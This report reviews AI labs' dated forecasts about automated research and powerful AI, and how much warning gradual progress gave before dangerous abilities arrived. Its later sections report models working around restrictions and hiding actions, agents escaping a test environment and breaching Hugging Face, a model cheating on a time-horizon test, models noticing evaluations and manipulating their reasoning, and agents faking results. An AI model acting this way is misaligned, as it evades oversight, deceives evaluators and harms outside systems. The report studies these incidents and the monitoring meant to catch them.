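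Criticism did not help much. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human experts later found. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over. One author said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The agents succeeded at the engineering, fixing broken servers, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers almost without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, they found much the same strengths and weaknesses.

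Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclosed this as a possible source of bias. The papers were poor enough that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

These experiments may understate what Anthropic's employees can do with AI. Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Epoch AI's test used Fable 5, so its 2% result may be a poor guide to what Anthropic's unrestricted internal models can do, though this caveat doesn't apply to Sol.

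### Why both kinds of finding can be true

METR measured how fast a lab improved with people and AI working together, while Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. measured what agents could do without people choosing the direction. These can be very different. Suppose a team runs 20 experiments a month and one in ten leads to a useful improvement, so it makes two improvements a month. If agents take over the coding and the team runs 60 experiments of the same quality, it makes six. If the agents also choose the experiments, they might run 200, but with a success rate of one in 200 they would find only one improvement, half of what the team found without them.

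METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and agents are best at research that improves performance on those tasks, such as adjusting a training method until a score goes up. A lab could make rapid progress this way with few new ideas. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell how much open-ended research contributes to frontier AI development compared with this kind of optimization.

A full doubling is harder to explain this way. On Cotra's assumptions, AI would have to save 87% of researchers' time. If researchers spend a quarter of their time choosing directions and judging results, and still do all of that themselves, AI can save at most 75%, which would raise the output of their labour fourfold. Three explanations could resolve the conflict. The true speed-up may be nearer 1.3 than 2. Internal models may help experts with judgement in ways that don't show up when agents work unattended.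 Or the ability to run more experiments may partly replace good judgement, because a team that can test ten ideas needn't pick the best one in advance, although it would then run short of chips for experiments sooner.

A better breakdown of research work would help decide between these. Epoch AI has made a first attempt, splitting the work of a frontier lab into more than 60 tasks in six categories and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one.

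### Plausible, begun or running away?

In April 2025, the first step of Google DeepMind's acceleration assumption was only plausible. It has now probably happened at one lab. Every value in METR's range is a speed-up, and its investigators saw much more evidence than they could publish. Some caution is still appropriate because attributing the speed-up to AI was a guess, and the public can't examine the reasons for it.

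There is much weaker evidence for the rest of the assumption, that each improvement speeds up the next. METR's chart uses a single, steeper straight line for the year since October 2025, rising about 29 points a year. A runaway loop would make the line curve upwards, but one year of scores from one company is too little to distinguish a gentle curve from a straight line. The case for a loop would be far stronger if the pace doubled again, to nearly 60 points a year, while computation kept growing at the same rate.

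Cotra thought it reasonable to expect the speed-up to compound by default, and calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Failing to find a bottleneck is weaker evidence than a measurement of r, and nobody has measured r for a modern AI lab. The chess estimate would be consistent with both the present speed-up and a later slowdown.

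Other labs may also be at a different stage. OpenAI has reported that its researchers use agents heavily, but that doesn't measure how much faster its models are improving. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's thresholds for both automating and accelerating machine learning research as not reached.

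## Have the dated predictions come true so far?

Most of the labs' dated predictions have deadlines between early 2027 and 2033, so it is too early to score them. By early December 2026, only Amodei's forecast about AI writing code and OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern had come due. Both concern how much of the labs' own work AI can do.

| Statement | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
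|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, though Anthropic reached about 90% of its own code some months later |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Not reached |
| OpenAI: automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Probably met on a loose reading, but OpenAI graded itself |
| Anthropic: "we expect" powerful AI | Early 2027 | Open, but unlikely |
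| OpenAI: core problems of aligning superintelligence solved | July 2027 | Not solved, and very unlikely to be by then |
| Amodei: "a decent chance" of powerful AI | Early 2028 | Open |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| Altman and Pachocki: AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research | March 2028 | Open, and arguably true already |
| Anthropic: powerful AI built "during this Administration" | January 2029 | Open |
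| OpenAI: superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | About 2030 | Open, and more credible than in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind: Exceptional AGI "plausible" | 2030 | Open, and now looks cautious |
| Anthropic: AI equals people at most intellectual tasks, "possibly" | March 2033 | Open, and now looks cautious |

Amodei's 2024 essay and Anthropic's submission to the White House also named an earliest date for powerful AI, so a later arrival would not make either statement false.

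### How much code does AI write?

When Amodei made his forecast about code in March 2025, he did not specify whose code he meant.

The deadline for the forecast that AI would write 90% of code passed in September. Two months later, Redwood Research judged that the forecast had not come true. Claude was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, but employees thought it made them only 20 to 40% faster.

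By January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 account of automation at the company, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The figures differ because Anthropic's leaders had included scripts and experimental code in their 90%, while the 80% covers only merged code that the company could trace to Claude. Other automatic tools produced some of the remaining merged code, so people typed less than a fifth of the total.

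Amodei's date was about four months too early for Anthropic's own code. He had also said that AI might be writing essentially all code by a date that passed two months before May, and in May it was still not doing so at Anthropic. His forecast looks worse for software in general. A company that makes coding agents should be among the first to reach 90%, so its figures are a poor guide to other firms.

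The code forecast was the nearest test of Anthropic's longer one, but not a very informative test. As Amodei noted in January, writing all of the code and doing an engineer's whole job are "very different things". Suppose that writing code takes half of an engineer's time, that AI writes a share s of it, and that AI-written code needs no human attention. The engineer then works

1 / (1 − 0.5s)

times as fast, which is 1.8 times at 90% and only twice at 100%. In practice, people do have to check the code, and Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thought this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

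### Did OpenAI build a research intern?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building a system that can handle well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a person a few days.

Much of its evidence showed how heavily its research staff were using agents. The median researcher used them only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, or roughly $150,000 over a working year. For the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was more than $7,000 a day each. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time.

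That ratio comes to about 25 hours of running time per person per working day, as if each researcher had one agent running around the clock. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt still adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they had much more computing power.

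Success rates are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether other agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. However, someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which would inflate the success rates if those tasks had mostly failed.

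An intern works under direction, so frequent intervention doesn't conflict with the definition. The requirement of "a few days" is harder to meet. The intervention figure OpenAI highlighted stops at eight hours, or one working day. METR estimated in November that leading models could complete tasks of about a working week half the time, which supports the company's claim. OpenAI's own November results are less favorable, because its agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The definition sets no success rate, so either result is compatible with a system that "can" do such work. It also leaves out the hundreds of thousands of processors Altman mentioned when he announced the goal.

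Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, measured its own progress and published the grade, which it based mostly on evidence about spending. That is fair, but OpenAI did not invent an easy definition at the last moment, since the press had reported in March that it described the goal in terms of tasks lasting a few days. It also published details that weakened its case, such as the intervention rate. Outsiders could run a stronger test by choosing a set of multi-day tasks in advance, stating how often the system must succeed and how much help it may have, and grading the results.

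### What remains before March 2028?

OpenAI said it was also making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If task length were the only obstacle, the date would look achievable. METR's time horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026, 16 months before the deadline. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach

40 × 2^(16/3.6) ≈ 870 hours

by then, or about five months of full-time work.

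Choosing what to work on is a bigger obstacle. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, high-level planning still made up a minimal share. Measuring by output exaggerates the gap somewhat, because making a decision takes far fewer words than writing a program.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work so far and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

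Those scores flatter the models, because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the person chose badly. On another 127 moments, when the person's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose well four times out of five, a model with these scores would win about

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 64% ≈ 29%

of all comparisons. It could still be useful as a second opinion, but a lab would lose by letting it make every decision.

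Whether people judge in March 2028 that OpenAI has met its goal will also depend on which version of the goal they apply. OpenAI may already meet the weaker version Altman and Pachocki gave in June, in which AI does a significant fraction of the research alongside staff. A system that runs whole projects by itself would need much better judgement than agents have shown so far.

OpenAI may also choose to miss the date. When the company declared the intern a success, Pachocki, who had presented the goal with Altman, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

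### Is powerful AI on schedule for early 2027?

Anthropic's window of late 2026 or early 2027 is still open. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's November 2025 essay on the forecast, took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, or the first six on a charitable reading. A model that Anthropic kept to itself would count, because the forecast doesn't require a public release.

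By early December 2026, AI met some parts of the definition but not the most demanding ones:

| Part of the definition | Position |
|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Strongest case in mathematics; clear weaknesses in chemistry and biology |
| Proves unsolved theorems | Met |
| Does everything a remote worker can do on a computer, better than the best people | Not met; none of the six models that Epoch AI tested on its own work reached its standard for an employee |
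| Completes tasks of hours, days or weeks alone | Met for well-specified tasks of up to about a working week, half the time |
| Works at 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies | Agents are usually several times faster than people; Anthropic dropped this part in 2025 |

Greenblatt's three tests all indicate that AI can't yet carry AI research forward without people, and that it is further from doing nearly all the remote work in other sciences or in offices. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that "large performance gaps persist" in Claude's ability to choose goals. In September, Amodei still hoped for "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026).

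Anthropic had published few intermediate milestones, so Greenblatt worked some out. The *AI 2027* scenario has AI at about the level of powerful AI in September 2027. Greenblatt thought that real AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, about 27 months of the scenario's events would have to fit into 17 months, so Greenblatt compressed them to around 60% of their original length. The result was a schedule for engineering work inside an AI company:

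| Date | Speed-up for research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks of about a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

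On task length, AI is well behind this schedule. Greenblatt guessed that models' time horizons on a company's own work were about half as long as on METR's tests. METR's November figure of 40 hours would then correspond to 20 hours of company work, or two and a half working days. Interpolating between the March and June milestones puts that level in about April, so AI was roughly seven months late.

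Greenblatt's own forecast was too slow. Greenblatt had expected AI in December 2026 to be near the schedule's March level, completing tasks that take almost a day and making engineers about 1.75 times as fast.

Anthropic's speed-up from AI may be on or ahead of schedule. Greenblatt thought making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. That matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's study of Anthropic. If both figures are right, Anthropic's engineers have already passed the fivefold gain scheduled for September. METR's estimate is very uncertain, but even its lowest plausible value implies more help from AI than Greenblatt expected by December.

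Greenblatt gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, and would have raised that to perhaps 15% if AI had kept to the whole schedule until June. Since then, AI has fallen further behind on task length, while Anthropic's research seems to have sped up more than almost anyone predicted. The forecast could still come true, but AI would have to advance more in five months than it did in the past year.

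### How firmly has Anthropic held the date?

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like its original view. Amodei's later essays moved the window back:

| Date of statement | Wording | Implied window |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "we expect" | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| January 2026 | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
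| June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold "only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

The middle of the predicted window for powerful AI moved about half a year later between March 2025 and January 2026, and about five months later again by June. The expected wait was one to two years in both January and June.

Amodei did not present these changes as corrections. In January, he introduced the new wording as something he had already written in 2024. His confidence did not simply fall. In January, he wrote that powerful AI "could" arrive within one to two years, but in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called it likely if the scaling laws held for that long. The January essay also makes a prediction that can be checked sooner. It says AI might be only one to two years from building its own next generation autonomously, so this could happen as early as January 2027.

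A deliberate delay by Anthropic has made the original date harder to judge. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. It will also wait 14 days before using any new model to help build later ones. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

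A model that starts pretraining in January will have little time for further training and tests before the end of April. If powerful AI arrives in June 2027, Anthropic can reasonably say that it would have met its date without the six-week delay, but a delay of that length would not explain missing the date by a year.

### Has OpenAI solved superalignment?

OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence and, with seven months left, has not solved them. In September, it wrote that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. It added that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that it could not assume safety research would keep pace.

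AI has made progress towards doing alignment research itself, as OpenAI's plan required. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a small version of the problem OpenAI set out to solve, in which people would have to supervise systems smarter than themselves.

Anthropic scored each method by how much of a gap it closed:

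share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. They designed all the experiments, though people chose the problem and decided how to score it.

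The experiment shows that AI agents can do alignment research when a problem has a clear score. But their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the experiment didn't produce a method that labs can rely on for their strongest systems. Many alignment problems also have no clear score. For example, people have no answer key for checking a superintelligent system's answers.

OpenAI had also said that success meant convincing the machine learning and safety communities. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to align even an AI system that could replace human AI researchers. Mowshowitz had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if a lab built it in 2027. These writers don't represent the whole field, but OpenAI's own statements contain little evidence that could convince anyone.

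The deadline matters more now than it did in 2023. OpenAI chose it because superintelligence might arrive this decade. That possibility has since become more credible, and the problem is still unsolved.

### Was Google DeepMind too cautious?

Google DeepMind called it "plausible" that Exceptional AGI, at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults, will exist by 2030. This claim is almost impossible to refute because it includes no probability. Suppose "plausible" meant a 20% chance and a sceptic gave 2%. If Exceptional AGI doesn't arrive, the result favours the sceptic by only

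(1 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 1.2

to one. If it does arrive, the result favours Google DeepMind by 0.20 / 0.02, or ten to one. The company could gain a lot of credit from being right and lose very little from being wrong.

Anthropic's forecast was riskier, but a miss could count against it less than its critics might expect. If "we expect" meant a 50% probability, a miss would favour Greenblatt's 6% estimate by 0.94 / 0.50, or about 1.9 to one.

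Google DeepMind's wording now looks too weak. AI already outperforms most experts in mathematics and completes week-long programming tasks, with four years left before the end of 2030. "Likely" would be closer to what many forecasters believe, though models would still need to get much better at judgement and at learning new skills on the job.

Planning around a cautious forecast isn't necessarily cautious. "By 2030" includes 2027 and 2028, and Google DeepMind wanted safety measures that it could put in place at any time. The wording would cause harm only if its staff treated 2030 as the deadline for those measures.

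### What do outside forecasters expect?

Some of the most closely watched forecasts changed sharply in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, use two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. This milestone is therefore at least as demanding as powerful AI.

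| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
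| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Sentinel, a forecasting group, had previously expected superhuman AI in 2031, according to a November report by Nextgov/FCW. Erdil gave both of his forecasts in a debate that Patel published the same month. Mowshowitz also reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thought AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also took their full model of AI progress and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was helping Anthropic. The median date in those futures was February 2027, or somewhat later when they also required AI's contribution to have been small in May 2026.

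Several of the methods depend on Anthropic's recent pace or its employees' reports of their own productivity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. METR's study influenced the new forecast more than any other source. If Anthropic's true speed-up is much smaller than METR thought, most of the dates would move later.

The speed-up was also very surprising. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given it less than a 4% chance of being so large by November. When a measurement is that unexpected, forecasters have to consider that the measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR would get such a result 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Starting from 4%, the chance that it is real becomes

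(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had been wrong. They had some reason to, since Anthropic's internal estimates were close to METR's, and what happened had only a 4% chance under the model, which may never have deserved much trust.

The group's record over the previous year is another reason for caution:

- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had.
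- In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said their dates had become only slightly earlier. They thought events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.
- In November, they decided that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of that scenario.

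Forecasters should update on new evidence, and dates that move by years in both directions within 12 months are not precise. Mowshowitz advised against any plan that would fail either if superintelligence arrived in 2027 or if it took longer.

Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree less than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests. "Full automation" is presumably a much broader milestone than AI that beats experts, because companies would also have to adopt the technology throughout the economy. On the more comparable question, Erdil gives a 20% chance before 2029, still well below the group's 35–65% before 2028. Even a 20% chance would be enough to justify preparing.

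Even the fastest of these forecasts don't make Anthropic's original date likely. Lifland and colleagues gave top-expert-dominating AI at most a 65% chance by the end of 2027, so their chance for the end of April, eight months earlier, must be lower. But if their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, OpenAI could reach its March 2028 goal several months early. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount.

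## Did gradual progress give the labs the warning they counted on?

Gradual progress appealed to the labs because they expected it to give early warning of dangerous abilities. The useful measure of that warning is lead time, the interval between the first clear sign that a dangerous ability is coming and its arrival. A lab needs enough lead time to build a safeguard against that ability.

Approximate continuity doesn't guarantee labs the warning they counted on, and Shah and colleagues expected them to have less time to make decisions as AI took over more of the research.

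### How much warning does a smooth curve give?

Suppose a safeguard takes L months to prepare and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every d months. While the lab prepares, task length grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of H hours, the lab has to start work when the horizon is H × 2^(−L/d). The table uses 40 hours for H, roughly the time horizon of the leading models in November 2026.

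| Preparation time | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling | Horizon at which to start (7 months) | Horizon at which to start (3.6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 30 hours | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 22 hours | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 months | 11 times | 100 times | 3.7 hours | 24 minutes |

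At the faster pace, a lab that needed a year to prepare would have had to start when the best models could do tasks that take a person half a workday. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was at about that level.

A lab that plans on the wrong doubling time loses lead time in proportion. If it assumes seven months and the true figure is 3.6, the 12 months it thinks it has are really

12 × 3.6 / 7 ≈ 6 months

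This can happen even if progress is gradual. Task length is only a rough proxy for danger, but other measures give similar results. Anthropic's first scaling policy aimed for tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute that worried the company. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, as earlier estimates imply, that buffer lasts less than seven months.

### May 2025: safeguards before anyone knew they were necessary

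Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model safely below that threshold. But the model had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to be near the threshold soon. It therefore decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next, most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need. Three months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with those protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively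 different from any model they had tried.

This is the best example of gradual progress working as the labs hoped, since Anthropic read the trend correctly and had the safeguards in place when it released the model. Three months was enough partly because much of the work was already done. The main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic had published research on them early that year, after thousands of hours of attempts to break them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that deciding early let Anthropic test and refine the protections before it needed them.

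Anthropic still could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It noted that this takes longer to determine as a model gets closer to a threshold, so testing takes the most time when a lab has little left. A lab can avoid this problem by adding a safeguard before it knows the answer, if the drawbacks are small enough to accept even when the safeguard turns out to be unnecessary. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate questions and used extra computation, but the company could remove them if they proved unnecessary.

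### Spring 2026: a model held back

Anthropic had less specific warning of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Early training results suggested the model had very strong general abilities, and later testing showed how far those extended to hacking. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in early February, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did this reliably on a similar test, and could also find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

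Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not make the model generally available. No threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy required this, according to the model's system card, so the decision rested on its leaders' judgement. Anthropic instead gave the model to large technology companies and other launch partners, and to more than 40 further organizations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* calls this a head start for defenders. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, also saw the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare.

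Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary leading model would have matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills around November, and that GPT-5.5 was only four or five months behind Mythos Preview. That head start is long enough to repair many flaws in well-maintained products, but probably not in all the older systems that depend on them. Anthropic also changed its release policy. Later in 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

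The warning period was shorter inside Anthropic. The company normally let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training looked satisfactory. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review in which specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments before the model could work as an agent on internal systems. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. An early version went into wide internal use on 24 February.

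The worst behaviour appeared only after that. Early versions of the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, including working around restrictions, and in a few cases seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and changed the model's training in response. It considered the risk manageable, but wrote that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent".

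A day of testing could hardly have caught behaviour this rare. Attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens exactly once in 10,000 times, a tester needs

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

samples, and they have to come from realistic conditions. The incidents tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic's automated tests struggled to imitate.

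Shah had made an exception for how models tend to behave, so smooth progress was not expected to prevent this kind of surprise. By Anthropic's measures, Mythos Preview behaved better than its predecessors, but it probably posed more risk because people trusted it with harder work and its rare failures could do more damage.

### Summer 2026: OpenAI stops to catch up

OpenAI had named the danger well in advance in its Preparedness Framework, a policy dating from December 2023 that sets its capability thresholds. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

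OpenAI also had a trend to follow in hacking contests, where its models' success rate rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The company said future models might reach High, the level below Critical, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, which also reports the contest results. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model called Astra. This possible case of Critical came at most about nine months after the warning about High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company was tightening security, monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent and pausing any internal activity with the model that did not meet the new standard.

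OpenAI was already dealing with a security incident from July, when AI agents in its cybersecurity tests got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI had plenty of warning about the agents' behaviour. CyberScoop reported that it emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two missed opportunities. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

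OpenAI therefore had the lead time but didn't use it. It had mainly monitored the activities it considered riskiest, such as its main training runs and its staff's use of new models, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which unintentionally encouraged some of the behaviour that OpenAI's tests were meant to contain.

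OpenAI then gained time by pausing some of its work. It first paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and restarted them case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many of Astra's training and testing jobs were waiting for more secure systems.

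The new monitoring adds checks that the earlier safeguards lacked. Automated systems now examine tool use during the training and testing of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and during all of Astra's other work. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as running the monitored models.

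A lab that gets too little warning can pause to make up the difference. If a safeguard takes L months to build and the lab had W months of useful warning, it has to wait L − W months before continuing safely. Kahn reported that OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after its first announcement, and rated it Critical. The speed suggests that OpenAI was close to having most of the safeguards it needed for release, though its internal systems needed longer.

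### Can tests still find the danger?

Lead time begins when a lab detects an ability, which requires tests hard enough to measure it. By 2026, labs were running out of such tests. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on part of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and the model solved every challenge on every attempt. It also beat the standard for top human performance on all the tasks Anthropic had used to show that its models could not yet greatly speed up AI research. Earlier models had passed that standard too, so the tasks could no longer rule out that ability.

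Anthropic then had to rely more on judgement. In a survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold for automated research, mainly because staff who used it every day did not find it close to replacing them. It was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

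Outside measurement had similar limits. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and as of May 2026 it had no figure for several recent releases, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not get a robust result because the model cheated.

Models can also notice that they are being tested. By examining Mythos Preview's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered this possibility in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. If a model behaved badly only when it suspected nothing, and its suspicions were spread evenly across the tests, the measured rate of bad behaviour would be

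0.71 × the true rate

which is a tolerable error. But suspicion may be concentrated in the most tempting scenarios, because they look the most artificial, and then the tests could miss almost everything that matters. Anthropic thought the rate low enough, given its other evidence, for a reasonably complete picture of the model's behaviour. It had not applied the method to older models, so nobody knows whether the problem is growing.

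Reading a model's written reasoning used to help with this. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on that reasoning was "progressively diminishing", because Astra can manipulate its reasoning and models can finish some complex tasks without writing any.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release remains necessary but can't be the main means of control. Both labs' experience supports that. Monitoring of real use found what Anthropic's review had missed, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert before the breach.

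### Models that users never see

Unless a model is available outside the lab, the public can't find abilities that the lab's testers missed. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before the company announced it, and only a few outside testers and pilot users had access.

OpenAI's incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally and that the public could not have examined. Europe's rules on reporting serious incidents may not cover that model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

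Outside investigators can partly make up for the lack of users. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI, but their investigation covered only 7–13 July. METR has since asked for much broader access in such cases, including the ability to run the models and study their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had by then recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

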